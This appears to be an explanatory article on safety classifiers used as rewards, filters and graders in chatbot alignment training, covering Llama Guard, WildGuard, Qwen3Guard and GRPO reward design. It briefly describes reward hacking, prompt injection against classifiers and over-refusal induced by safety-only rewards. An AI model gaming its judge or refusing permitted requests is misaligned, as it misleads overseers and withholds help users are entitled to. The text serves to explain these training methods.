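# Safety classifiers as automated harm judges in alignment training

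## What human labels do in safety training, and what a classifier takes over

A safety classifier is a language model that labels messages as safe or unsafe under a written list of harms, called the safety policy, which typically covers violent crime, self-harm, hate and sexual content. Companies built these classifiers, also known as guard models, to moderate chatbots. The classifier checks what users type and what the chatbot answers, and the company blocks whatever breaks the policy. Developers now also use the classifier's labels during a chatbot's training to reward its answers, clean the text it learns from and grade the result. Paid human annotators used to make many of these judgements. An automatic system that makes them in training or testing is called a judge.

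*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) prints answers from two successive versions of Meta's chatbot to a user who asks for a scam email requesting 10,000 dollars. The early version wrote the email, a fluent plea from a traveller who has lost wallet and phone to robbers and promises to pay everything back. The later version declined, explained that such emails are unethical and potentially illegal, and offered other help. The first answer does what the user asked, so the training process needs a signal from outside the text to mark the second as the one to encourage.

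### The human-label route

Annotators at Meta first wrote prompts that might provoke an unsafe answer, along with a safe answer to each, and Meta trained the model to imitate those answers. After a few thousand safety examples, the model's own safe answers were often more detailed than the average annotator's, so Meta had annotators compare answers instead of writing them.

At this stage, an annotator wrote a provoking prompt, read two responses from different versions of the model, picked the safer one under Meta's guidelines and marked how much better it was. This produced a preference pair, which consists of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. In the scam case, the refusal is chosen and the email rejected. "Preference" is a slightly loose term, because the annotators were applying a written policy, much as a classifier would later. Before hiring them, Meta tested candidates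 on sensitive topics and ranking answers, among other things, and required them to agree with its criteria on 80% of the questions.

Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons in 14 weekly batches, covering both helpfulness and safety. Safety was the smaller part; one experiment on the data mix used about 0.1 million safety samples and 0.9 million helpfulness samples. For safety pairs, the annotators also recorded whether each response was safe. Meta excluded pairs in which the annotator had preferred an unsafe response to a safe one. Of the remaining pairs, 18% had a safe chosen response and an unsafe rejected one, 47% had two safe responses, and 35% had two unsafe responses. So in 82% of these pairs, the annotator was ranking two responses that were both safe or both unsafe.

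A reward is the number that training tries to raise, and a reward model is the network that produces it. Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and a separate one for safety, because the two aims pull against each other. The safety model learned from all of Meta's safety comparisons and an open set of 43,966 comparisons from the AI company Anthropic, with a tenth of helpfulness data mixed in. For each pair, training lowers the loss

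loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

where r is the score of a response and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the refusal scores two points above the scam email, the loss is about 0.13. If they tie it is 0.69, and if the email leads by two points it is 2.13, so the model learns to push the scores apart in the annotators' direction.

Meta's finished safety reward model was much better at telling safe responses from unsafe ones than at ranking two responses of the same kind. It agreed with the annotators on 94.3% of pairs with one safe and one unsafe response, but on only 56.9% of pairs with two safe responses and 59.9% of pairs with two unsafe ones, where chance would give 50%. Training on comparisons alone also left the boundary between safe and unsafe unclear. When Meta added a second loss term that used the annotators' safe and unsafe labels directly, in effect building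 a safety classifier into the reward model, the share of unsafe responses scoring below 0.5 rose from 73.0% to 90.4%.

In the last step, reinforcement learning, the chatbot writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely. Early versions of Llama 2-Chat used rejection sampling, which draws several answers to a prompt, keeps the best-scoring one and trains on it. Later versions added Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which updates the model after every small batch of fresh responses. The reward came from the safety score if the prompt was tagged as risky or the safety score was below 0.15, and from the helpfulness score otherwise. The scam prompt is of the risky kind, so the email's fluency would not raise its reward.

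Meta then subtracted a KL penalty, which grows as the trained model drifts from the model it started as. The penalty is the average, over the trained model's responses, of the logarithm of how much more likely each response has become, multiplied by a small constant. If the trained model is 22,000 times as likely as the starting model to write a certain refusal, the logarithm is about 10. Meta used a constant of 0.01 for its smaller models, so the penalty for that refusal would be about 0.1. The penalty keeps training stable and limits reward hacking, in which a model raises its score by exploiting the judge's errors while human evaluators rate its answers poorly.

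The 0.15 threshold illustrates the standard measures of accuracy. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful. Meta reports 0.89, so of 100 responses below the threshold, 89 were unsafe and 11 were false alarms. Recall is the share of harmful items that the judge flags. It was 0.55, so the threshold caught 55 of every 100 unsafe responses and missed 45. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), or 0.68 here. The low recall did limited damage because training used the safety score for prompts with the risk tag, whatever the score was.

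### Where a classifier can enter

This pipeline can use a safety classifier at four points, most directly as the reward. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) trained chatbots using scores from Jev, a commercial judge that returns only a probability. On harmful prompts, the reward was one minus the probability that the response is harmful. If the judge gave the scam email a 0.97 probability of harm, the email's reward would be 0.03. This method requires no comparisons and no reward model trained for the purpose.

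A classifier used as a filter decides which texts the model sees. OpenAI had a toxic-language detector built partly for this purpose, according to Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*. A classifier can also label preference pairs. If it passes the refusal and flags the email, it produces the same pair as the annotator. Using a model's judgements in place of people's is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a method that Anthropic's Constitutional AI made known. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey written from a statistical perspective, describes the change as replacing the probability that a human prefers one response to another with the probability that an AI does, while the rest of the procedure can stay the same.

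Finally, a classifier can grade the finished model. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) is a typical case. It uses Llama Guard 3, a later version of Meta's classifier, to check each response against fourteen categories of harm. A classifier that has already supplied the reward is a poor choice of grader, since the model may have learned the classifier's blind spots during training. Careful studies therefore use a held-out judge that was not used for the reward. Lee and colleagues kept two such judges solely for measurement.

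### Three kinds of judge

Papers use the terms "reward model", "guard" and "LLM judge" loosely. The systems they refer to differ in their inputs, their outputs and the source of their criteria for harm.

| | Safety classifier | Preference reward model | LLM grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | A conversation, usually with the safety policy | A prompt and a response | A prompt, a response and written criteria |
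| Output | Safe or unsafe, often with a probability and the category broken | A single score, higher for better | Whatever the instructions ask for: a verdict, a grade, a choice |
| Source of labels | Examples marked safe or unsafe under a policy, by people or by other models | People's comparisons of responses | None for this task; a developer writes the criteria and the model's general training does the rest |

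*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the classifier with a user who asks how to buy a tiger in America and a chatbot that suggests stealing one from a zoo. The question is safe, but the answer is unsafe because it falls under criminal planning. A preference reward model would give that answer a low score, which would mean little until it was compared with the score of another answer.

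An LLM grader is a general-purpose model with instructions. In *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026), the trained model judges its own responses under ten instructions, one for each type of harm, and the reward depends on the probability it assigns to the word "Safe" versus "Unsafe". An unsafe response receives a penalty of 1.0, a safe one receives a reward of 1.25, and a safe response that is also friendly receives 2.50, so a refusal that offers a legal alternative scores higher than a curt one. The extra reward for friendliness concerns manners more than harm, and a safe-or-unsafe label can't record it.

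Classifiers, graders and reward models overlap. Llama Guard is a classifier, but it takes its policy as text input, as a grader does. Llama 2's reward model learned from safe and unsafe labels, as a classifier does. It is more useful to know where a model's labels came from than which category it belongs to, because the source shows whose judgement the training copies.

### Measuring the judge and the trained model

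Precision, recall and F1 depend on where the developer sets the threshold, but AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not. AUROC is the probability that a randomly picked harmful response gets a higher harm score than a randomly picked harmless one. If two harmful responses score 0.9 and 0.4 and two harmless ones score 0.6 and 0.1, the harmful response has the higher score in three of the four pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75. A classifier that scored responses at random would have an expected AUROC of 0.5.

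A judge whose probabilities serve as rewards also needs to be calibrated, so that about 80% of the responses it gives a 0.8 chance of harm are in fact harmful. Calibration is usually summarized as the average gap between the predicted probability of harm and how often harm actually occurs. On one set of responses with human labels, Lee and colleagues found a gap of 0.014 for Jev and 0.049 for Llama Guard 3. A judge that is well calibrated on average can still pass harmful responses with high confidence, and reviewing only its uncertain cases won't catch them. Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful responses in the same set.

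All these figures are calculated as if the human labels were correct, but people disagree. Cohen's kappa measures how much two annotators agree beyond what chance would produce. It equals (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement). If two annotators each call 10% of responses harmful, they would agree on 82% by chance, so an actual agreement of 90% gives a kappa of only 0.44. In Lee and colleagues' audit of 200 responses, chosen partly because judges disagreed about them, the two annotators had a kappa of 0.21.

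Two further measures describe the trained model. Attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that draw a response judged harmful. Before Lee and colleagues trained it further, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave such responses to 86 of the 300 requests in HarmBench, a standard test. That is a rate of 0.287, though another judge could have counted differently. Over-refusal is the refusal of harmless requests, often because they resemble harmful ones. Touvron and colleagues tested Llama 2-Chat on 210 borderline prompts, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack", a sweet. Developers need both figures because a model that refuses everything has a perfect attack success rate of zero.

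### Why developers switched

The most obvious reason to replace human labels with AI ones is cost. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimated that an AI preference label cost $0.06 and a human one $0.67, excluding annotator training and model setup. The gap has since widened. Lambert's regularly updated textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), gives 2026 prices of $1 to more than $10 for a human preference label and less than a cent for an AI one.

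Speed matters as much because training is now often online, meaning the model learns from responses it has just written, and each response needs a verdict before the next update. Lee and colleagues used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to one prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They sampled 8 responses to each of 32 prompts at every step, so a 300-step run needed 76,800 verdicts. A person who read 250 passages in a nine-hour shift would need 307 shifts to get through them all. Fees for the automated judge were about $2 per run.

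That comparison somewhat overstates the classifier's advantage. Meta also used a model to score responses during reinforcement learning, so nobody read every response. But people had to keep this reward model up to date. As Llama 2-Chat improved, its responses stopped resembling the ones the reward model had learned from. This could quickly make the reward model less accurate, so Meta collected new comparisons before each round. A developer who uses a ready-made classifier avoids this repeated collection, but that doesn't show that the classifier stays accurate as the trained model changes.

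Labelling can also harm the people who do it. Perrigo reported that around three dozen workers in Kenya, employed by the outsourcing firm Sama, labelled descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence for OpenAI, for take-home pay of roughly $1.32 to $2 an hour. Workers reported labelling 150 to 250 passages a shift, while Sama put the figure at 70. All four workers Perrigo interviewed described lasting mental harm, and Sama ended the work eight months early. The harm came from labelling training data for a classifier, OpenAI's toxicity detector, so it is not a strong argument for automation.

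People are still exposed to disturbing material once the classifier exists. *Locating Risk* (2025) observes that as routine annotation becomes automatic, the remaining workers get more of the disturbing material, and their work includes simulating harmful behaviour to test models. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) reports that such testers face strains similar to those of moderators and data labellers, and that there is little empirical research on them. Fewer people probably read disturbing text for each model trained, but it is much less clear that those who still do are better off.

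A classifier replaces some of the human judgements in the old pipeline and only moves others to an earlier stage. People largely stop comparing responses, but someone still has to write the safety policy and settle what it means in hard cases. One Kenyan labeller, unsure whether a story with ambiguous consent counted as sexual violence, asked OpenAI's researchers, and the documents that Perrigo saw record no reply. The classifier will repeat whatever label such a passage receives in every training run that uses the classifier. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data has high noise and low bias, while AI data has low noise and high bias. Unlike bias, noise tends to average out over many labels.

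People still label responses as safe or unsafe, but they now do it to build the classifier, and they do less of it. Meta's in-house red team labelled 13,997 prompts and responses for Llama Guard. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes how developers at the Chinese company Alibaba assembled more than 1.19 million samples for Qwen3Guard, a family of classifiers. Other Qwen models voted on labels for the samples that had none, with a small set of human annotations as the reference. The votes matched human labels on a validation set with an F1 above 0.9.

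## How a safety classifier turns a conversation into a verdict

Llama Guard is a language model trained to answer one kind of question in a fixed format. Meta made the first version, released in December 2023, by further training the smallest Llama 2 model, which has 7 billion parameters. The input is a page of text containing the question, the safety policy and a conversation, and the output is one or two lines. Most later classifiers are variations on this first version.

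### What goes in

The classifier's prompt begins with the task of checking one speaker's messages for unsafe content. It then gives the safety policy as a numbered list of categories, followed by the conversation and instructions for the answer. The first line of the answer must read "safe" or "unsafe". If it reads "unsafe", a second line must list the numbers of the violated categories.

The original policy had six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, criminal planning, guns and illegal weapons, controlled substances, and self-harm. For each one, Meta listed what an assistant should not do and what it can do. Under criminal planning, for example, the assistant should not help anyone plan a theft, but it can explain how people commit crimes if the explanation is not detailed enough to use as a plan. The policy doesn't specify how much detail is too much, so whoever labels the examples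 has to decide. When someone expresses an intent to self-harm, Inan and colleagues count any response that doesn't link to health resources as unsafe, "even if entirely supportive". Another company could reasonably allow a supportive reply without a link, and its classifier would then give the opposite verdict on that reply.

The task names either the user or the assistant as the one to judge. In the tiger conversation from the previous section, the classifier should output "safe" if the task names the user, and "unsafe" with the number for criminal planning if it names the assistant. To judge the user, a developer leaves the assistant's reply out of the input. Inan and colleagues separated the two tasks because users generally ask for information and assistants generally provide it. The moderation tools available at the time, which companies had built for online content, didn't distinguish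 between users and assistants.

The classifier reads its rules and the conversation in the same prompt, so it may mistake text in a message for an instruction. Inan and colleagues warn that someone could use this trick, known as prompt injection, to alter or bypass the verdict.

### From two token scores to a verdict

A language model writes one token, which is a word or part of a word, at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Llama 2's vocabulary has "safe" and "unsafe" as single tokens, so the probability of the answer's first token can serve as the classifier's score.

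*Shieldstral* (2026), a technical report on a classifier from the French company Mistral AI, gives an explicit formula for this step. That classifier answers "yes" or "no", but with Llama Guard's two words the formula becomes

P(unsafe) = exp(z_unsafe) ÷ (exp(z_unsafe) + exp(z_safe))

where z is the score of a token. Suppose the advice to steal a tiger gives "unsafe" a score of 1.2 and "safe" a score of 0.4. Then exp(1.2) is 3.32 and exp(0.4) is 1.49, so the probability is 3.32 ÷ 4.81, or 0.69. Only the gap between the scores matters. Scores of 11.2 and 10.4 would give the same result.

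With a threshold of 0.5, which Shieldstral uses, the developer flags this answer as unsafe. With a threshold of 0.8, the same answer passes, because its gap of 0.8 is below the 1.39 needed for a probability of 0.8. A company can raise the threshold to get fewer false alarms or lower it to get fewer misses, without retraining the classifier. Someone who sees only the written verdict can't make this adjustment, because the verdict is "unsafe" whether the probability is 0.69 or 0.99.

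The formula uses only the probabilities of the two tokens it compares. This is harmless as long as the model puts nearly all its probability on those two. But if something in the conversation causes the model to depart from its usual output format, "unsafe" might get a probability of 0.009 and "safe" 0.001, and the formula would still return a high score of 0.9.

A developer can also score each category separately by listing only that category in the policy and reading the first token again, which takes six runs for six categories.

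### What Meta trained it on

Meta built Llama Guard's dataset from an Anthropic collection of human conversations about harmful topics. It kept only the first message of each conversation and had one of its own Llama models write new responses, some cooperating and some refusing. Meta's in-house red team, which usually attacks models to find their weaknesses, then labelled each prompt and each response as safe or unsafe and assigned each a category. This produced 13,997 labelled examples. Meta set aside a quarter of them for testing and used the other 10,500 or so for training.

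The full set had 3,915 prompts about criminal planning but only 166 about guns and 89 about self-harm. After the split, the classifier had roughly 70 prompts and 70 responses from which to learn Meta's self-harm policy, including the unusual rule about supportive replies.

Meta also altered the policy text during training. Sometimes it removed categories that an example did not violate and kept the label. Other times it removed every category the example did violate and changed the label to "safe". The advice to steal a tiger is therefore unsafe only when the list includes criminal planning, so the classifier must use the list to get both cases right. Meta also shuffled the category numbers to stop the model from memorizing them.

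This training makes it possible to replace Meta's policy with another one. When Inan and colleagues tested Llama Guard on data labeled under OpenAI's policy, switching the prompt to OpenAI's category names and short descriptions improved the results slightly, and adding a few examples of each category improved them more. Changing the policy in the prompt evidently doesn't remove everything the model learned from Meta's labels.

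The current version is Llama Guard 4, from April 2025. Meta's developer documentation page *Llama Prompt Guard 2* lists no later one. According to NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b*, the model has 12 billion parameters, accepts both images and text, and covers fourteen categories. Thirteen come from a taxonomy by the industry consortium MLCommons, and the other covers abuse of tools that run code.

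Several of the newer categories require knowledge that a classifier may not have. A response counts as defamation only if it is verifiably false and likely to injure a living person's reputation, and the election category covers factual errors about when and how to vote. Llama Guard 4 has only the conversation and what it learned in training, so it cannot look up a polling date. Its documentation recommends more complex systems for uses where these categories matter most.

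Meta has reused training data from one version of Llama Guard to the next. Llama Guard 3, which Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-8B* describes as covering eight languages, was trained on the original examples and newer human and synthetic ones. Llama Guard 4 was trained on the Llama Guard 3 data and new material, some of it translated from English. Some of the red team's decisions from 2023 therefore probably still affect its verdicts.

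### Refusals and disputed content

Suppose a user asks how to kill a Python process, meaning how to stop a computer program. One chatbot might explain the command, while another might mistakenly refuse to give instructions for violence. Both responses are harmless, so a classifier with only "safe" and "unsafe" labels would label them the same. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to argue that refusal needs its own label. Its classifier, also called WildGuard, labels whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal. Developers need the refusal label to measure over-refusal.

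To get examples of both refusal and compliance, Rao and colleagues sent each prompt to a range of models with an added instruction either to refuse or to comply. An early version of the classifier had trouble with responses that complied but included caveats and warnings, so they had OpenAI's GPT-4 write more of those. They also disguised many of the prompts with two to seven tricks taken from real users' attempts to get around safety training. They disguised both harmless and harmful requests, which keeps the classifier from treating every disguise as a sign of harm.

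Qwen3Guard also reports refusals, and it adds a third safety verdict, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on the context or on whose policy applies. Developers can count such content as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode).

The training data contained few examples of controversial content, whether from people or from models, so Alibaba's Qwen team produced the "controversial" label by comparing two deliberately skewed classifiers. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the team had noticed that the mix of training examples affects how tolerant a classifier becomes. When they doubled the share of safe examples, the classifier passed some borderline content that it had previously flagged.

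The team split its training data into two halves. On one half it trained a lenient classifier and a severe one, by giving one of them extra safe examples and the other extra unsafe examples. Both classifiers then labelled the other half. Where they agreed, the verdict stood, and where they disagreed, the example became controversial. The team then swapped the halves and repeated the process, so that no classifier labelled text from its own training. (The description of this step assigns the extra safe examples to the severe classifier, which contradicts the team's own finding and is probably a slip.)

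Suppose the data include a bomb recipe, a cake recipe and a question about how pickpockets choose their victims. Both classifiers would flag the bomb recipe and pass the cake recipe. If only the severe classifier flags the pickpocket question, that question gets the new label.

The result resembles the band between two thresholds on a single score. It shows where a verdict depends on the training mix, which is not quite the same as where people disagree. For example, Qwen3Guard's policy has a category for false information about government actions and historical events. If the original labels all favoured one side of a disputed event, both skewed classifiers would probably learn that side and give the same verdict, so the dispute would not be marked. The team used a human-labelled validation set to decide how far to skew the two classifiers, so human judgment partly determined the width of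 the band.

### Reasoning before the verdict

Llama Guard gives its verdict in its first word, whereas GuardReasoner writes out an analysis before giving its verdict. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *GuardReasoner*, built the model by collecting about 127,000 labeled examples and having OpenAI's GPT-4o write the reasoning for them. GPT-4o was given the prompt, the response and the correct labels, and wrote about 460,000 steps leading to those labels, or between three and four per example.

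Because GPT-4o was given the label in advance, its reasoning justifies the label rather than independently checking it. If an annotator had wrongly marked a harmless question as harmful, GPT-4o would have had to generate an argument that the question was harmful, and GuardReasoner would have been trained on that argument.

Liu and colleagues then trained the classifier further on hard cases. They had it judge each example several times and kept the examples it sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. They turned these into preference pairs, with a correct analysis as the chosen response and an incorrect one as the rejected response, and gave more weight to examples with more wrong answers.

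In *RSafe*, Zheng, Ji and colleagues (2025) dropped the model-written reasoning. Their classifier makes several attempts at each example and gets a reward for reaching the labelled verdict, plus a smaller one for using the required format. They trained it with GRPO, which compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. For example, if the format is worth 0.1 and a correct verdict 0.9, and two of three well-formatted attempts are correct, the rewards are 1, 1 and 0.1, with an average of 0.7. Training then reinforces the two correct attempts by 0.3 each and discourages the wrong one by 0.6. Nobody has to write or approve the reasoning, but every reward still depends on a label.

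Reasoning complicates the scoring method described above. The model writes a paragraph or more of analysis before its verdict, so the verdict's probability depends on the analysis it happened to write. A second run may produce a different analysis and a different verdict. Liu and colleagues used this variation to find hard cases. Writing the analysis also makes classification slower.

### Classifiers for a developer's own policy

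A classifier limited to its original categories may pass anything outside them. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how to download Netflix shows without paying. If the policy covers violence and illegal tactics but has no category for copyright, the classifier labels the question safe. With RSafe, a developer can add the missing category to the instructions without further training.

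OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two reasoning models, with about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters, that anyone can download. The developer supplies a policy along with the content, and the model reasons about how the policy applies to the content. Its main purpose is to work from unfamiliar policies. Llama Guard also takes its policy as input, but that policy is a variation on the one used in training.

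Two smaller classifiers from 2026 offer the same flexibility without the written reasoning. Shieldstral, which Mistral AI released in August, has 3 billion parameters and takes the policy as a yes-or-no question, such as whether a text promotes physical violence. According to *Introducing Shieldstral*, the company avoided a fixed list of harms because security researchers may need material that would hurt users of a mental health service. Musubi's PolicyLM has 1.7 billion parameters and scores a text from 0 to 1 on several categories in one pass. Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak (2026), in *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models*, present it as fast enough for live chat, whereas models that write out an answer can take seconds per check.

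To train a small model to follow unfamiliar questions, Mistral AI had a language model rewrite harmless texts so that each one broke one rule but not a closely related one. One such text encourages someone to set a building on fire once the people inside are asleep. The correct answer is "yes" when the question is about encouraging violence and "no" when it is about a neighbouring category. A classifier that only recognizes alarming text will get half of these questions wrong. Meta deleted categories for the same purpose, but Mistral AI's method covered 73 narrow categories and produced about 4.4 million examples.

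### Who supplied the labels

As training sets grew from thousands of examples to millions, people labelled a shrinking part of them.

| Classifier | Training examples | Source of the labels | Human labels used as a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard (2023) | About 10,500 | Meta's in-house red team | The remaining quarter of the red team's examples |
| WildGuard | 86,759 | Largely GPT-4, with some from older datasets and OpenAI's moderation tool | An audit of 500 items and a separate test set |
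| Qwen3Guard | More than 1.19 million | Largely votes among Qwen models, later revised by other models | A small reference set |
| GuardReasoner | About 127,500 | Four existing datasets, with reasoning by GPT-4o | Existing test sets |
| Shieldstral | About 54.1 million | Public datasets filtered by a language model, plus synthetic examples | Existing test sets |

The last figure overstates the amount of distinct text because Mistral AI paired each passage with several questions and duplicated many of the "yes" examples to balance the set.

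WildGuard gives the clearest evidence of how well a model's labels match people's. Rao and colleagues had human annotators label 500 of the items that GPT-4 had labelled. GPT-4 agreed with the annotators' majority on 95% of the refusal labels and 92% of the labels for harmful prompts, but on only 82% of those for harmful responses. People also agreed less about harmful responses than about refusals. On the test set, where three annotators labelled every item, agreement was 0.50 for harmful responses and 0.72 for refusals, measured by a version of kappa for more than two annotators. The harmful-response label is therefore the least reliable of the three, although it matters most when a classifier judges a chatbot's answers.

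Rao and colleagues set the test labels by majority vote, then ran GPT-4 on the same items and inspected the disagreements by hand. This catches careless human errors but misses mistakes that GPT-4 shares with the annotators. Mistral AI went further with its public datasets and deleted examples when a language model disagreed with the existing label. Many of those labels were surely wrong, but others may have recorded judgements that people make and the language model doesn't, which the classifier can't learn from deleted examples.

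Developers also reuse labels from other classifiers' training sets, and can easily lose track of where those labels came from. Liu and colleagues say the four datasets used to train GuardReasoner provide mainly human-annotated labels, but 68% of the examples in those datasets came from WildGuard's training set, which GPT-4 had largely labelled.

Alibaba's streaming version of Qwen3Guard is another step removed from people, because much of its training signal came from the ordinary version. The streaming version checks a response token by token while the chatbot is still writing, so it needs to learn where a response turns harmful. To find that point, the Qwen team cut each harmful response off after every token and had several models continue it. If the ordinary Qwen3Guard flagged at least 85% of the continuations, the token became a candidate. A large Qwen model then judged only the text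 up to that token. The team marked the first token that failed both checks as the start of the harm.

The Qwen team chose the 85% figure because the results aligned well with human annotations in a pilot. For the final test, annotators marked the first harmful sentence in each response because they agreed too little about individual tokens. The team discarded the responses on which the annotators still disagreed.

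Human judgement enters the ordinary Qwen3Guard at three points, although models cast most of the votes on its labels. The Qwen team wrote the safety policy, which, for example, counts depictions of violence as violent content. The team also gathered the seed prompts for each category, from which models generated many more, and used a small human-labelled set to combine and check the models' votes. An F1 a little above 0.9 on that set can mean that about one in ten of the "unsafe" labels differs from what a few annotators decided. If those annotators interpreted the policy too narrowly, models that did the same would score better and would repeat the mistake across more than a million examples.

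Developers who use a classifier that accepts any policy can start from existing policies. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) introduced a set of policies for gpt-oss-safeguard, which saves developers some of the writing by letting them adopt OpenAI's decisions. A developer who writes a new policy also needs a way to check whether the classifier applies it as intended. ROOST, a non-profit that provides open safety tools, planned a workshop with Musubi for October 2026 where participants could run their own policies through several models and see where the verdicts differed. When two models disagree about a passage, the person who wrote the policy has to decide which is right.

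## How a verdict becomes a reward

A developer has to convert a classifier's verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" into a reward before using it to train a chatbot, and the choice of formula greatly affects the chatbot's behavior. Using the same classifier with different formulas, Alibaba's Qwen team produced one chatbot that refused 97% of test requests and another that refused 5%.

### One GRPO step

GRPO compares several responses to the same prompt. Suppose the model being trained writes eight responses to the request for a scam email. Seven refuse and one contains the email. The simplest reward is 1 if the classifier labels a response safe and 0 otherwise, so the group's average is 7 ÷ 8, or 0.875. A response's advantage is its reward minus this average, which is +0.125 for each refusal and −0.875 for the email.

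The update then makes each refusal slightly more likely and the email much less likely. Every token in a response has the same advantage, so training discourages the email's friendly greeting as much as its request for money. Two limits keep the update small. The KL penalty keeps the model near its starting point, and a second limit applies to the ratio between a token's current probability and its probability when the model wrote the response. If the second limit is 20%, making a refusal's tokens more than 1.2 times as likely does not improve the training objective any further. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this limit along with the rest of the method.

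In GRPO, if all eight responses in a group are safe, the average reward is 1 and every advantage is 0, so the model learns nothing from the group. The same happens if all eight are unsafe, because every advantage is again 0.

Lee and colleagues used a graded reward, one minus the probability of harm. Suppose the classifier gives the seven refusals harm probabilities of 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05 and 0.07, and the email 0.92. The average reward is 0.855, so the email's advantage is −0.775 and the refusals' advantages range from +0.075 to +0.135. If another refusal, with a harm probability of 0.04, replaces the email, the average reward rises to 0.965 and the advantages range from −0.035 to +0.025, so even an all-safe group produces a weak signal.

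Standard GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a measure of how widely they spread.

| Group of eight | Rewards | After subtracting the average | After dividing by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven safe, one unsafe, 0/1 reward | 1 and 0 | +0.125 and −0.875 | +0.38 and −2.65 |
| Eight safe, 0/1 reward | All 1 | All 0 | All 0 |
| Seven safe, one unsafe, graded reward | 0.93 to 0.99, and 0.08 | +0.075 to +0.135, and −0.775 | +0.26 to +0.46, and −2.64 |
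| Eight safe, graded reward | 0.93 to 0.99 | −0.035 to +0.025 | −1.94 to +1.39 |

With 0/1 rewards, dividing by the group's standard deviation gives extra weight to rare outcomes. It doubles the advantages in a group that splits four to four and triples them in one that splits seven to one. If all the rewards in a group are identical, the advantages are still zero.

With graded rewards, the division can greatly magnify small differences. In the all-safe group, it multiplies them by 55, so the refusal with a 0.07 probability of harm gets an advantage of −1.94, not far from the scam email's −2.64. The same refusal had a positive advantage in the group that contained the email. If one alarming word caused the refusal's slightly higher score, training would push against that word almost as hard as against fraud.

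### Groups without a signal

How often does a group contain both safe and unsafe responses? If the model answers a prompt safely with probability p and writes G responses, Chen and colleagues give the chance as

P(mixed) = 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

If each response has probability p of being judged safe, a group of eight has a 99% chance of containing both safe and unsafe responses when p is 0.5, but only an 8% chance when p is 0.99 or 0.01. A group without that mix gives no training signal. Losing the signal does little damage at 0.99, since the model already behaves well, but at 0.01 the model almost always fails and rarely learns from it. When Chen and colleagues trained reasoning models on harmful prompts with a 0/1 safety reward, half of the eight-response groups were entirely unsafe.

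Many developers add an entropy bonus, which rewards varied responses, to keep the model exploring. When every response in a group is unsafe, only this bonus and the KL penalty still act on the model. Chen and colleagues show that the two together raise each response's original probability to a power below 1 and rescale the results. If the bonus and the penalty have equal weight, the power is 0.5, and two unsafe responses with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 move to 0.75 and 0.25, which makes the model more varied but no safer. In their experiments, the share of unsafe responses to difficult prompts stayed high while those responses became more varied.

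One remedy is to give the model a written safe response to imitate alongside the GRPO update. When Chen and colleagues did this with Qwen3-8B, the share of safe responses to harmful prompts rose from 24% to 50%. *CHASE* (2026) describes a similar fix in two stages. GRPO first gets the model to refuse some of the time, and the developers then select the best refusal to each prompt and train the model to imitate it.

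### Why a reward for safety alone leads to refusal

Suppose a flat refusal passes the classifier 99.9% of the time, while a careful answer that offers a legal alternative passes 90% of the time. Under the 0/1 reward, refusals average 0.999 and careful answers 0.9. Because the reward has no penalty for being unhelpful, training shifts the model towards refusing, even if the classifier was wrong to fail every careful answer that it failed.

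The habit of refusing can spread to harmless requests because the same weights produce responses to both harmful and harmless requests. Adding harmless prompts to the training doesn't necessarily help. If someone asks for a cake recipe, a recipe and a refusal are equally safe, so a group of eight responses produces no signal whether it contains recipes, refusals or a mix. The reward therefore doesn't favor answering over refusing.

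An empty response can get a perfect safety score, just as a refusal can, because it contains nothing harmful. *From Shallow to Deep* (2026) adds a general reward model to its safety signal partly to stop the trained model from writing empty responses.

How much training increases refusal varies by model. In Chen and colleagues' tests, ordinary GRPO raised over-refusal from 0.4% to 25.6% on an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, but left it at 0.8% on Qwen3-4B. They used a general reward model, so the problem is not limited to safety classifiers.

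The usual solution is to reward different things on different prompts. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) uses GPT-4o to reward refusals of harmful requests and penalise refusals of harmless ones. Chen and colleagues score harmful prompts for safety only. On harmless prompts, they use the lower of the safety score and the average of the safety, usefulness and honesty scores. A needless refusal that scores 0.9 for safety, 0.1 for usefulness and 0.8 for honesty would earn 0.6 instead of 0.9. When they removed this rule from their full method, over-refusal on Qwen3-8B rose from 1.2% to 7.8%.

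Even with a safety classifier, these designs depend on someone having already sorted the prompts into harmful and harmless. If a legitimate question is sorted as harmful, training will teach the model to refuse it.

### The Qwen3-4B experiment

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* compares a reward for safety alone with one that also counts helpfulness and refusals. The trained model was Qwen3-4B, which can answer directly or, in thinking mode, write out its reasoning first. Qwen3Guard's 4-billion-parameter version supplied the safety and refusal labels.

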